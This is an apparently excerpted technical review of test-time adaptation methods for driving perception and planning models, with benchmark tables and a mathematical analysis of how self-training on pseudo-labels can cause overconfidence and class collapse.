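| Source model | 13.8 | 26.7 | 55.0 | not reported |
| Tent | 19.3 | 34.6 | 55.2 | 88 |
| CoTTA | 47.6 | 35.3 | 55.7 | 179 |
| Reg-TTA3D | 49.3 | 61.0 | 56.9 | 206 |
| MOS | 51.1 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 3,088 |
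| FIND | 54.7 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 194 |
| Supervised | 73.5 | 73.5 | not reported | not reported |

A single pass of online adaptation can match the older offline methods. From Waymo to KITTI, ST3D reached 61.8% and ST3D++ 65.6% with the same detector design, while the best offline method since then reached 73.7%. Like offline self-training, online adaptation is weak when the new sensor is sparser. From Waymo to nuScenes, FIND raised precision only from 0.8% to 2.0% for pedestrians and from 17.2% to 19.7% for cars, compared with 34.9% for the supervised detector on cars.

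Only Tent fits into the 100 milliseconds between scans. FIND takes about two scan intervals and MOS about 31, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 43 metres. These averages exclude the delay from collecting scans in batches of eight, where the first scan waits 0.7 seconds for the eighth. A car could detect objects in each scan immediately with the current weights and update the weights in the background, but the boxes would then come from a slightly older model than in the experiments.

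Li and colleagues report only average precision, which depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If adaptation changed the scores of three boxes from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, average precision would stay the same, but a planner with a cut-off of 0.5 would react to all three boxes instead of two. Calibration could therefore be much worse even where this table shows a large gain.

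### How FIND separates shape from sensor effects

FIND works on the points inside each predicted box. It centres them, links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives close pairs a larger weight:

A_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

From these weights it computes a matrix called the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where D holds each point's total weight on its diagonal. The eigenvalues λ of L lie between 0 and 2 and act as frequencies. At a low frequency, values change gradually from one neighbour to the next, as positions do along a car door. At a high frequency they jump between neighbours, as they do at edges and in noise. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors and X holds the point coordinates, a filter that keeps a share h(λ) of each frequency gives

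X_filtered = U h(Λ) Uᵀ X

where Λ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal.

Discarding the high frequencies as noise would be the obvious choice, but Li and colleagues found differences between nuScenes and KITTI at every frequency. Removing low frequencies destroyed the overall shape of a car, and removing high ones erased details such as wheels. They therefore split the range into 12 bands and looked for a sign of sensor dependence that needs no comparison between datasets. Bands whose energy varied most from object to object within one dataset also differed most between datasets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94. FIND sets the initial filter from source statistics collected before deployment:

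share kept = exp(−(standard deviation / mean) / 10)

A band whose standard deviation equals its mean keeps 90%, and one whose standard deviation is ten times its mean keeps 37%.

During the drive, FIND runs two copies of the detector. The first receives only points that keep enough of their distance from the box centre after filtering (initially a fifth), and its boxes become pseudo-labels. The second receives the original points plus a random amount of the sensor-dependent part, and trains on those pseudo-labels with the detector's ordinary loss. Two further loss terms adjust the two filters to the incoming scans and keep their shares adding up to one at each frequency.

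The choice of filter greatly affects the results. In adaptation from Waymo to KITTI, the full method scored 67.1% with its flexible filter, 50.2% with a smooth polynomial filter and 39.1% with a hard cut-off.

FIND can only filter objects that the detector has found. When Li and colleagues deleted 10% of the predicted boxes before building the graphs, precision for nuScenes-to-KITTI adaptation fell from 54.7% to 52.1%. Adding 10% false boxes lowered it by only 0.4 points. In a harder test, from Waymo to corrupted KITTI scans, deleting boxes put FIND slightly behind MOS. False boxes harm FIND less than missed objects do, and distance and bad weather mostly cause misses.

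They also tested fog, rain and snow in sequence without resetting the model. On snow, MOS scored 60.9% in sequence and 62.7% when it adapted directly from the source model, which itself scored 59.3%, so MOS lost more than half of its gain in the sequence. FIND scored 64.0% in sequence and 64.9% separately. The weather was artificial, and the sequence never returned to clear scans. Each condition came only once, so this is a much shorter test than the ten rounds of ACDC.

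### Class and depth uncertainty from a single camera

A monocular 3D detector draws 3D boxes from one camera image, so it has to estimate distance without measuring it. In *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) added increasingly strong noise to KITTI images and found that the entropy of the class predictions and the detector's estimate of its own depth error rose together. They designed their method, DUO, to lower both kinds of uncertainty.

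MonoTTA (2024), the strongest baseline, adjusts the class scores. It raises the probabilities of high-scoring classes and applies negative learning to low-scoring ones, training the model on what an object is not. This avoids using a doubtful class as a pseudo-label.

DUO addresses a weakness of plain entropy minimisation. In the noise experiment, entropy minimisation strongly raised scores that were already high but barely changed low ones, so the detector went on missing difficult objects. Supervised detectors deal with this imbalance through focal loss, which ST3D's detectors also use. For the true class, it is

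loss = −α (1 − p)^γ log p

The factor (1 − p)^γ directs training towards uncertain objects, but the formula requires the true class, which is unknown during the drive. Hu and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the logits h and the label y:

loss = f(h) − yᵀ g(h)

where f and g depend only on the model's output. If the model is close to a minimum of this loss, the gradient with respect to h is nearly zero, and solving for y gives

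y₀ = (∇g)⁻¹ ∇f

The soft label y₀ depends only on the predictions. DUO replaces the true label in the focal loss with an approximation of y₀, and Hu and colleagues call the result conjugate focal loss.

When γ is 0, y₀ equals the predicted probabilities p, and DUO's class loss becomes α times the entropy. The class loss is thus a reweighted form of the entropy minimisation in Tent, and it uses no more information than Tent about which class is correct. The derivation also assumes that the source model is already near a good solution, which becomes less plausible as the shift gets more severe.

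Depth needs a different approach, because training the detector to lower its predicted uncertainty backfires. The detectors in these tests make several depth estimates, some from the geometry of key points on the object and one by direct regression, and average them, giving more weight to those with lower predicted uncertainty. When Hu and colleagues minimised that uncertainty, it fell much faster for the direct estimate, which has no geometric constraint. Suppose three estimates start with equal uncertainty and are weighted by its inverse. If the direct estimate's uncertainty falls to 0.1 and the others' only to 0.8, the direct estimate gets 80% of the weight. The predicted uncertainty of the combined depth is then much lower, although the depth may be no more accurate than before.

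DUO therefore leaves the stated uncertainty alone and smooths the depth map. It computes the direction that the surface faces at each pixel, called the normal N, from the change in depth between neighbouring pixels. Then it penalises abrupt changes in that direction:

penalty = ‖2N(u, v) − N(u+1, v) − N(u−1, v)‖²

with a matching term for the vertical direction. The penalty is weaker at edges in the image, where depth may really jump, and it applies only inside boxes whose class uncertainty is below a running average. A confident false box still qualifies. The penalty also can't detect a wrong overall distance, because adding five metres to every depth leaves all the normals unchanged.

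Hu and colleagues tested the MonoFlex detector on KITTI images with 13 severe corruptions, and on real changes of light and weather in nuScenes (average precision, %; the KITTI scores are for cars):

| Test | Source model | Tent | MonoTTA | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, mean of 13 corruptions | 4.5 | 19.7 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| KITTI, fog | 7.7 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| nuScenes, day to night | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
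| nuScenes, sunny to rainy | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

On the artificial corruptions, Tent accounts for most of the gain, possibly because it recomputes the normalisation statistics. At night, DUO scores almost three times as high as Tent but is still far too inaccurate for driving. These experiments used batches of 16 images on KITTI and 4 on nuScenes.

Li, Hu and Duan, who all worked on DUO, later included it in their lidar comparison. When adapting from Waymo to KITTI, DUO scored 62.4% and took 158 milliseconds per scan, making it slightly less accurate than MOS but about 20 times faster.

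Average precision does not measure whether a detector's stated uncertainty still matches its errors after adaptation. If a detector places a car 30 metres away with a stated uncertainty of 3 metres, a planner can leave room for the error. If adaptation reduces the stated uncertainty to 1 metre while the typical error stays at 3 metres, the planner will leave too little room. Comparing stated depth uncertainty with actual depth errors before and after adaptation would test for this directly.

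### Lidar segmentation and how much the sensor observed

In lidar segmentation, every point or cell needs a class, including distant ones with a single laser return. If all of them contribute equally to an update, guesses about sparse regions can change the parameters the model uses everywhere. GIPSO (2022), an early online method, used geometric cues to propagate labels. Jiang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *No Adaptation Without Observation*, instead weight each part of the scan by how well the lidar observed it.

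Their method projects the scan onto an image-like grid. For each cell, it counts the returns h that agree on the depth d and computes

s = log h − 0.5 log d

A cell with four returns at 10 metres gets an initial score of 0.23, and one with a single return at 40 metres gets −1.84. The method subtracts the scan's median score from each cell's score, divides by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies this number by a second score based on how many neighbouring cells contain returns. In a scan with a median of −0.8 and an interquartile range of 1, the near cell's final score is about 0.69 if all its neighbours contain returns, and the distant cell's is about 0.17 if none of its neighbours do.

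Despite what the paper's title suggests, this observability score is a gradual weight, so poorly observed cells still contribute a little. The neighbour score ranges only from 0.67 for an isolated cell to 0.94 for a fully surrounded one. The depth score is relative to the current scan, so about half the cells get at least 0.5 by construction. If thick fog degraded the whole scan, the least degraded cells would still count as well observed.

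The backbone of the network stays frozen, and only small added layers, called prompt adapters, learn during the drive. Their correction to a cell's features is multiplied by the observability score o:

new features = old features + o × correction

For training targets, the method keeps a prototype of each class, which is a running average of the features of confident, well-observed cells. It compares each cell with all the prototypes and converts the similarities into target probabilities q. The adapters then reduce

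loss = Σ o · w · KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the current prediction, KL measures how far p is from q, and w is larger where p gives little probability to the class that q favours.

A high observability score is evidence that a surface exists, but it doesn't show that the surface's label is correct. For example, a nearby pole with dozens of returns gets a high score, so if the model confidently labels it a pedestrian, the pole's features enter the pedestrian prototype.

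The targets could also have an unusual effect on calibration by making the model underconfident. The published formula applies a softmax directly to cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. With the 19 classes of SemanticKITTI, even a perfect match can't give a target above 0.29. Training on such flat targets would lower confidence, perhaps far below accuracy, whereas entropy minimisation raises it. Jiang and colleagues report only mIoU, so the size of this effect is unknown.

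They tested transfers between SemanticKITTI, which adds point labels to KITTI's scans, and nuScenes. HGL (2024) is another method that uses geometry:

| Method | SemanticKITTI to nuScenes, mIoU % | nuScenes to SemanticKITTI, mIoU % | Time per scan, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 32.0 | 37.4 | not reported |
| Tent | 30.6 | 38.1 | 0.37 |
| GIPSO | 33.4 | 40.3 | 3.21 |
| HGL | 34.5 | 45.1 | 0.55 |
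| Observability-weighted prompts | 35.1 | 46.7 | 0.03 |

Adaptation took 0.03 seconds, which would fit between two scans, but the test used a data-centre graphics card that few cars could carry. The version of Tent in this comparison updated every parameter, while the original updates less than 1%. This difference may partly explain Tent's poor result and the computation it required.

The 9.3-point gain when adapting from nuScenes to SemanticKITTI reflects both online learning and an earlier stage, in which Jiang and colleagues trained the adapters for ten epochs on labelled source scans. The other methods didn't require this earlier stage, and the comparison doesn't show how much each stage contributed. It also doesn't show how much the observability score helped when the dataset changed. On the standard test sets, where training and test scans come from the same dataset, the score added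 0.3 points on SemanticKITTI and 0.4 on nuScenes.

### Checking a driving model against the car's own motion

An end-to-end driving model goes from sensor data to a planned path in one network, so updating its perception also changes how it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model using its prediction of where the car will be in half a second, which can be checked against the car's measured position once that time has passed. A perception model on its own lacks this signal.

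Their method, P²-TTA, combines this signal with entropy:

loss = perception entropy + ‖predicted position − observed position‖²

The first term is the average entropy of the model's object or segmentation probabilities. Used alone, it would further lower the score of a half-hidden pedestrian whose binary score is 0.4. The second term compares the car's current position with the position the model predicts for it when rerun on the previous frame.

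P²-TTA changes only selected normalisation scales and shifts, about 0.1% of the parameters on average. At each update, it limits every one of these parameters to within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values. It then recomputes the position error and keeps the update only if the error has fallen. For example, if the model predicted that the car would move 5.0 metres but it moved 4.4, the squared error is 0.36. If the updated model predicts 4.6 metres, the error falls to 0.04 and the method keeps the update. If it predicts 5.1 metres, the error rises to 0.49 and the method restores the previous weights.

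Most of the tests were open loop, which means that the model planned on recorded drives without controlling the car. On nuScenes, L2 error is the distance between planned and recorded positions, and the collision rate is the share of plans that would hit something. Fang and colleagues averaged both over the next one, two and three seconds. The results below are for six models with severe camera noise:

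| Model | L2 error, m: clean | Noisy | Adapted | Collisions, %: clean | Noisy | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 5.29 | 4.60 | 1.61 | 5.13 | 4.03 |
| UniAD | 0.94 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
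| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Fang and colleagues report that the models recovered 36.4% of their lost L2 accuracy on average. CoIRL-AD, which had lost only two centimetres and regained nearly all of it, raises that average considerably, and the other five models averaged 24.7%. The mean recovery for collisions was 30.0%.

Fang and colleagues tested adaptation without artificial noise, in conditions closer to ordinary deployment. They trained SparseDrive on Boston drives and ran it in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation lowered the L2 error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres in One-North, from 1.08 to 0.98 in Queenstown and from 1.32 to 1.25 in Holland Village, and collisions fell in all three. The unadapted model's error in Boston was 0.61 metres, so most of the gap between the two cities remained.

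With the safeguards on, adapting UniAD with both parts of the loss reduced its collision rate under noise from 0.95% to 0.72%. Position feedback alone improved the L2 error but raised the collision rate to 0.99%, so a model can follow the recorded path more closely while its plans become slightly more dangerous. Entropy alone lowered the collision rate to 0.83% but hardly changed the L2 error. Dropping the check that rejects bad updates raised the collision rate to 0.96%, even with both losses.

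Open-loop tests also make the position signal unusually informative. Humans drove the cars that recorded nuScenes, so the observed position shows, after a short delay, what a competent driver did. When the model controls the car, the observed position is largely the result of the model's plan. If the model plans to drive too close to a cyclist and the car does so, the prediction matches the observation. The signal can still reveal slipping tyres or errors in the model's speed estimate, but it no longer provides an example of good driving.

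The signal also depends on accurate positioning. When Fang and colleagues added motion blur and GPS errors of about 1 metre, adaptation recovered 57.5% of UniAD's lost L2 accuracy. It recovered 3.9% with errors of 2 metres and nothing with errors of 4 metres. Heading errors grew alongside the GPS errors.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the planned path without other road users reacting to it, the model adapts for one step before planning. Adaptation raised the overall score, which combines safety, comfort and progress on a 100-point scale, by less than one point for each of the seven planners. Noise had lowered DiffusionDrive's score from 88.0 to 78.1, and adaptation raised it to 78.9.

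The closed-loop evidence, in which the model controls a simulated car and other vehicles respond, covers ten routes in Bench2Drive. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose for all five models tested:

| Model | Driving score: clean | Noisy | Adapted | Routes with a collision: noisy | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
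| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The direction of the results is encouraging, but a crash on one more or one fewer route changes a model's collision rate by ten percentage points. Where Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation, which biases the comparison in favour of adaptation. Two of the five models crashed on as many routes after adaptation as before it.

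Adaptation took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card, ranging from 8 for CoIRL-AD to 47 for UniAD. Many systems could accommodate this extra time. In the nuScenes experiments, the model was reset after every scene, which lasts only about 20 seconds, so the results don't show whether it would drift over a whole drive.

Fang and colleagues did not measure calibration error. The check on each update compares only the car's predicted and actual positions, so an update that improved the predicted path would pass even if it made the model overconfident about the objects around the car.

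## How a confident error reinforces itself

If a camera model labels ten pixels "road" with a confidence of 0.70 each, and seven of the labels are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on those pixels. If it then trains on these labels, it becomes overconfident within a few steps, although its accuracy stays the same. The worked examples below use invented numbers, and the experiments come from image classification and small simulations, not from driving.

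### Ten pixels at 70% confidence

With two classes, road and not road, a single logit z gives the probability of road, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A confidence of 0.70 corresponds to a logit of about 0.85. The loss on the pseudo-label "road" is −log p, and its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p). A gradient step of size 1 therefore changes the logit to

z ← z + (1 − p)

The same step applies to all ten pixels, because the loss contains only the pseudo-label and they all have the same one:

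| Steps | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Confidence keeps rising towards 1, so the gap approaches 0.30, the share of wrong labels. Entropy minimisation also raises confidence, but more slowly, reaching 0.74 after the first step. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent made a real network increasingly overconfident on noisy CIFAR-10 images even though the noise did not change.

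*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear classifiers. If nothing limits the size of the weights, the classifier can minimise its pseudo-label loss by multiplying all of them by a large number, which scales up every logit without changing any prediction. The paper also shows that if the pseudo-labels are the model's own unaltered probabilities, such as 0.70 for road and 0.30 for not road, the loss is already at its minimum, so self-training leaves the model unchanged.

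### How an error spreads to similar inputs

The ten-pixel example assumes that each logit can move independently. In a real network the pixels share weights, so training on one changes the predictions for others. In a linear classifier, the logit is the inner product of the weights and the input's features, z = w · x. Training on input a with the pseudo-label "road" then changes the logit of input b by

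change in z_b = (1 − p_a) · (x_a · x_b)

The more similar the features, the larger the change.

Suppose four pixels show pedestrians in dark coats against a wet road. The model wrongly labels three of them "road" with a confidence of 0.70. It correctly labels the fourth "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.55, against 0.45 for road. Each pixel's feature vector has length 1, and the inner product of any two is 0.8.

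In the first step, the three errors raise the fourth pixel's road logit by 3 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.72, while its own correct label lowers it by 0.45. The net rise of 0.27 lifts its probability of road from 0.45 to 0.52, so its label changes to "road". In the second step, all four labels raise the road logits. The three original errors reach a confidence of 0.90, and the fourth pixel, which the model classified correctly at the start, is now "road" with a confidence of 0.75.

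The same calculation shows how self-training can correct a mistake. If three of the four labels had been correct and the fourth wrong, the three would have changed the fourth to the right class. The outcome depends on which label is more common, and predicted with more confidence, among inputs that the network represents similarly.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* describes the same behaviour in deep networks. Inputs with similar features receive similar gradients, so entropy minimisation adjusts the predictions for whole groups of inputs together instead of correcting each one separately.

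### A bias that exists before adaptation

The outcome depends heavily on how the shift has already distorted the predictions. The medical study compared the true share of a class with the share that the model predicted before and after entropy minimisation. Two tests used tissue images from hospitals that the model had not seen, and two used corrupted ImageNet photographs:

| Shift | Class | True share, % | Predicted before, % | Predicted after, % |
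|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital, mild shift | normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| New hospital, severe shift | normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Adaptation removed most of the bias in the hospital with the mild shift, but it removed the tumour class altogether in the hospital with the severe shift. The shares imply that the model had missed at least 26% of the tumours in the first hospital and at least 70% in the second. This fits the four-pixel example, where the group moves towards the label most of its members already have.

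Before adaptation, the model labelled a quarter of the foggy photographs "geyser", probably because fog resembles steam. After adaptation, it gave that label to nearly all of them. Tent did much better on severe fog in the ImageNet-C comparison described earlier. Recomputing batch statistics may have removed enough of the fog's effect in that comparison for the entropy steps to start from better predictions. The network in the medical study used group normalisation, so it did not recompute these statistics.

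Kang and Guo show how such a bias can arise in models trained on image-text pairs. These models compare an image's features with the features of each class name. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, so one class name can become the closest match for all of them. Suppose all the image features in a batch lie within a distance ε of a common direction, and the closest class leads the next one by a margin ρ along that direction. With K classes and a softmax temperature τ, the average probability of the leading class is at least

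1 − (K − 1) · exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

provided that ρ is greater than 2ε. For 19 classes, a margin of 0.10 and a temperature of 0.01, the bound is 67% at ε = 0.03 and 96% at ε = 0.02. A small further loss of variety in the features can therefore move a batch from a strong bias to near-collapse without any training. Entropy minimisation then starts from that bias and strengthens it.

### Why a confidence filter can make this worse

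The usual defence is to discard uncertain pseudo-labels. This helps when most errors have low confidence, as ST3D's lidar results showed for poorly fitted boxes, but it can do harm when the errors have higher confidence than the correct predictions that would counteract them.

In the four-pixel example, a threshold of 0.60 keeps the three errors at 0.70 and discards the correct label at 0.55. Without the correct label to counteract them, the errors raise the fourth pixel's probability of road from 0.45 to 0.63 in one step, compared with 0.52 without the filter. The pixel now passes the threshold with the wrong label. The three original errors also score higher, so they pass by a wider margin the next time.

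A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as the model grows more confident. A threshold of 0.80 would exclude the ten road pixels in the first example from training. If training on other pixels raises every road logit by 0.6, the ten pixels' confidence rises to 0.81 and all ten, including the three errors, enter the training set without any new evidence about them.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested a filter over much longer runs than usual. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), blends one image corruption into the next over 7.5 million ImageNet photographs, and keeps the source model's accuracy roughly constant throughout each run. The easy, medium and hard versions differ in that accuracy. ETA is the filtering part of EATA. It skips predictions with high entropy and those that resemble the average of earlier predictions. These are mean accuracies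 (%) for a 50-layer network, with a shorter stream of 750,000 corrupted images for comparison:

| Method | Shorter stream | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

ETA looks clearly successful on the shorter stream, but on the medium version of CCC its accuracy was slightly below Tent's and far below the unadapted model's. Updating only the normalisation statistics still helped, so the accumulated training caused the drop in accuracy.

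The filter was lenient, however, accepting any prediction with an entropy below about 2.76, which is close to that of a prediction spread evenly over 16 classes. A stricter filter might have lasted longer. EATA also penalizes changes to important weights, but its accuracy still fell almost to chance when Press and colleagues loosened its threshold further. The results show that filtering can fail over a long run, but they don't identify a safe threshold for a driving model.

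### Rare classes and repeated frames

Adaptation can eliminate a rare class from a model's predictions even if every pseudo-label is correct at the start. Suppose the model correctly labels 95 pixels as road, with a confidence of 0.90, and 5 as pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.70. Adaptation can change only a single shift added to every pixel's road logit.

The road pixels pull this shift up by 95 × 0.10 = 9.5, and the pedestrian pixels pull it down by 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. Averaged over the 100 pixels, the net change in the first step is 0.08 in favour of road. Each pedestrian pixel pulls harder as the model's confidence in its label falls, but there are too few to outweigh the road pixels. After about twenty steps the model labels the pedestrian pixels "road" as well, and from then on they also pull the shift up.

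A real network has many parameters and can sharpen its predictions for both classes at once if their features differ enough. The example applies most closely where pedestrians and background look similar, such as at night. It also shows why labels that start out accurate are not a sufficient safeguard.

Consecutive frames make the imbalance worse because they repeat the same objects. A pole that the model mistakes for a pedestrian may appear in 30 frames during three seconds of driving. The model then receives 30 nearly identical wrong gradients, whereas 30 unrelated images would probably contain different kinds of errors. Other frames may show no pedestrians, leaving no pedestrian examples to counter a drift towards the background classes.

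Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, tested several methods on CIFAR-10-C images in batches dominated by a few classes, although every class appeared equally often over the whole run. CoTTA's error was 82.2% in the first pass, nearly twice the source model's 43.5%. In the original CoTTA test, which did not group images by class, its error was 16.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels, because part of this failure comes from batch-normalisation statistics, which also become less reliable when a batch lacks variety.

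### A theory of collapse with two classes

Hoang and colleagues define collapse as the point at which a model has stopped predicting some set of classes that still occur in the data. They consider it irreversible without a reset. Once a model stops predicting "cyclist", it produces no cyclist pseudo-labels from which to relearn the class.

To study how this happens, they use a classifier simple enough to analyse. Each input is a single number drawn from one of two bell curves, with class 0 centred at μ₀ and class 1 at μ₁. The classifier stores a mean and variance for each class, initially the true ones, and predicts the class whose curve is higher at the input. Each step of adaptation has three parts:

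1. The classifier assigns a pseudo-label to every input in a batch.
2. The researchers deliberately change some correct class-1 labels to class 0, imitating the errors caused by a shift.
3. The classifier moves its stored mean for each class a fraction η of the way towards the average of the inputs with that label, and updates the variance similarly.

The error rate ε is the share of inputs predicted as class 0 that belong to class 1. The paper calls this the false-negative rate, although that term usually means the share of class-1 inputs that a model misses.

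If class 1 makes up a share p₁ of the data, the classifier collapses onto class 0 exactly when ε reaches p₁. At that point it labels every input class 0, so the wrong labels are those given to class-1 inputs. If the two classes have equal shares, centres at 0 and 2, and a variance of 1 each, the curve for class 0 widens to cover both classes, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

The main theorem describes how the classifier gets there. Let D be the distance between the two true centres, d the expected distance from the stored class-0 mean to the centre of class 1, and p₀ the share of class 0. Then

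d_t − d_(t−1) ≤ η p₀ (D − d_(t−1)/(1 − ε_t))

The right-hand side is negative, so the stored mean drifts towards the wrong class, whenever

ε_t > 1 − d_(t−1)/D

With centres at 0 and 2, D is 2 and d starts at 2, so any positive error rate starts a drift. For the drift to continue, the error rate must exceed 10% at d = 1.8 and 25% at d = 1.5. A steady error rate of 10% therefore moves the stored mean from 0 to 0.2 and no further, so the classifier collapses only if its errors become more frequent as it drifts.

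The theorem assumes these rising error rates and doesn't prove that adaptation produces them. The accompanying simulation suggests that it can. Hoang and colleagues gave the classifier 6,000 inputs in batches of 10, set η to 0.05 and changed 10% of the correct class-1 labels at each step. Although that percentage was fixed, the true error rate grew, because the class-0 curve drifted and captured more and more class-1 inputs. Eventually the classifier labelled everything class 0. Without the deliberate errors, the same classifier stayed accurate.

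The theory assumes that class shares stay constant, that the classifier starts out perfect and that the added errors run in only one direction. None of this holds for a driving model, so the theory is more useful for identifying what affects the risk: how often errors occur, how quickly the model learns from them, how common each class is and how far apart the classes are.

Tests on a real network support the last of these. RoTTA is a teacher-student method designed for streams in which examples of the same class arrive together. Its error was 24.6% on its first pass through CIFAR-10-C, exceeded the source model's on the seventh, and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. By the end, it labelled nearly every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". Classes with similar features in the source model were more likely to merge. In a street scene, road and sidewalk, or pedestrian and rider, would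 therefore be more likely to merge than road and sky.

### From early gains to later harm

Whether entropy minimisation collapses depends on the data as well as the method. Press and colleagues define collapse as the adapted model becoming less accurate than the source model. They found that Tent collapsed on CCC but not on CIFAR-10-C, even after 100 million images. They reproduced both outcomes in a model with only two adaptable parameters.

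The data are two overlapping clouds of points on a plane, one for each class. The model is a batch-normalisation layer followed by a logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between the clouds. Press and colleagues trained the model on clean points, then rotated the points by 20 degrees and added noise, mostly in a direction almost perpendicular to the one separating the classes. Tent adapted the two normalisation scales, and changing their ratio turned the boundary.

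With a variance of 4 in the noisier direction, the boundary moved to a position with high accuracy and stayed there. With a variance of 25, it reached that position and then kept turning until the model separated the points by their noise instead of their class. Entropy kept falling while accuracy dropped.

The stronger noise makes it easier for entropy minimisation to produce confident predictions. Predictions have low entropy for points far from the decision boundary, whichever side they are on. When noise spreads the points more widely than the difference between the classes does, a boundary perpendicular to the direction of the noise leaves more points far away. In this example, the loss can fall and accuracy can rise early on even if the model later collapses.

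Real networks can quickly go from improving to getting worse. On separate ImageNet corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) investigated this reversal by tracking the network's embeddings, the feature vectors it computes for each image before classifying it.

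In one experiment, Tent ran for 50,000 updates on three collections of corrupted ImageNet photographs. The analysis used 16 broad classes and measured how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far the cluster centres lay from the average embeddings of clean images in the same classes. In more than 98% of cases, the clusters became tighter both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. At first the clusters stayed close to the clean-image averages, and tighter clustering went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). Later they moved away from those averages, and a larger move went with a greater loss of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79).

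Tent doesn't change the final classification layer, which learned its boundaries from the original training embeddings. Tighter clusters help as long as they stay near the training embeddings for their class. If a cluster drifts away, the layer can assign all of it to the wrong class with high confidence. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but don't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy.

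Another experiment from the same study suggests that self-training doesn't need confident, correct predictions to learn from. Press and colleagues took images with moderate Gaussian noise and removed every one that the source model classified correctly, about 45% of the training set. They adapted the model on the remaining images and tested it on separate ones. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they used all the images. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten most probable, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

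Errors therefore do not always reinforce themselves. With 1,000 classes, wrong predictions can spread over many labels, so they may not pull the shared parameters in any one direction. Sharpening these predictions can still adjust the features in ways that suit noisy images in general. In the collapses described above, many errors shared the same label, as when the model labelled a quarter of all foggy images "geyser". Errors are less likely to cancel out in a driving model with about 19 classes, a few of which cover most of the scene.

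### When self-training corrects errors

Kumar and colleagues identify conditions that limit the damage mathematically. They consider a classifier that trains on its own labels as the data shift in small stages from the source to the target. Their theorem for linear classifiers with two classes makes these assumptions:

- At every stage, some linear classifier can separate most of the data with a clear margin.
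- Each shift is smaller than that margin. The measure is the farthest distance that any input has to move to turn one stage's data into the next.
- The share of each class stays the same.
- The weights have a maximum size R, which rules out the solution of simply scaling them up. The margin is then 1/R.

If each shift has size ρ and the source loss is α₀, then after T shifts, with unlimited unlabelled data, the loss is at most

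(2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) · α₀

The source model labels most of the slightly shifted data correctly because few points have crossed its decision boundary. Training on those labels while limiting the size of the weights moves the boundary to restore the margin, which prepares the classifier for the next shift. If the source classifier makes no errors and the classes remain separable, the classifier continues to make no errors as the data shifts.

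The guarantee weakens quickly even when the initial error is small. With a source loss of 1% and shifts one fifth as large as the margin, the bound grows by a factor of 2.5 with each shift. It is about 6% after one shift, 39% after three and 98% after four. Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially, so a better proof can't remove that growth under these assumptions. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) later proved a much better bound for gradual self-training under weaker assumptions.

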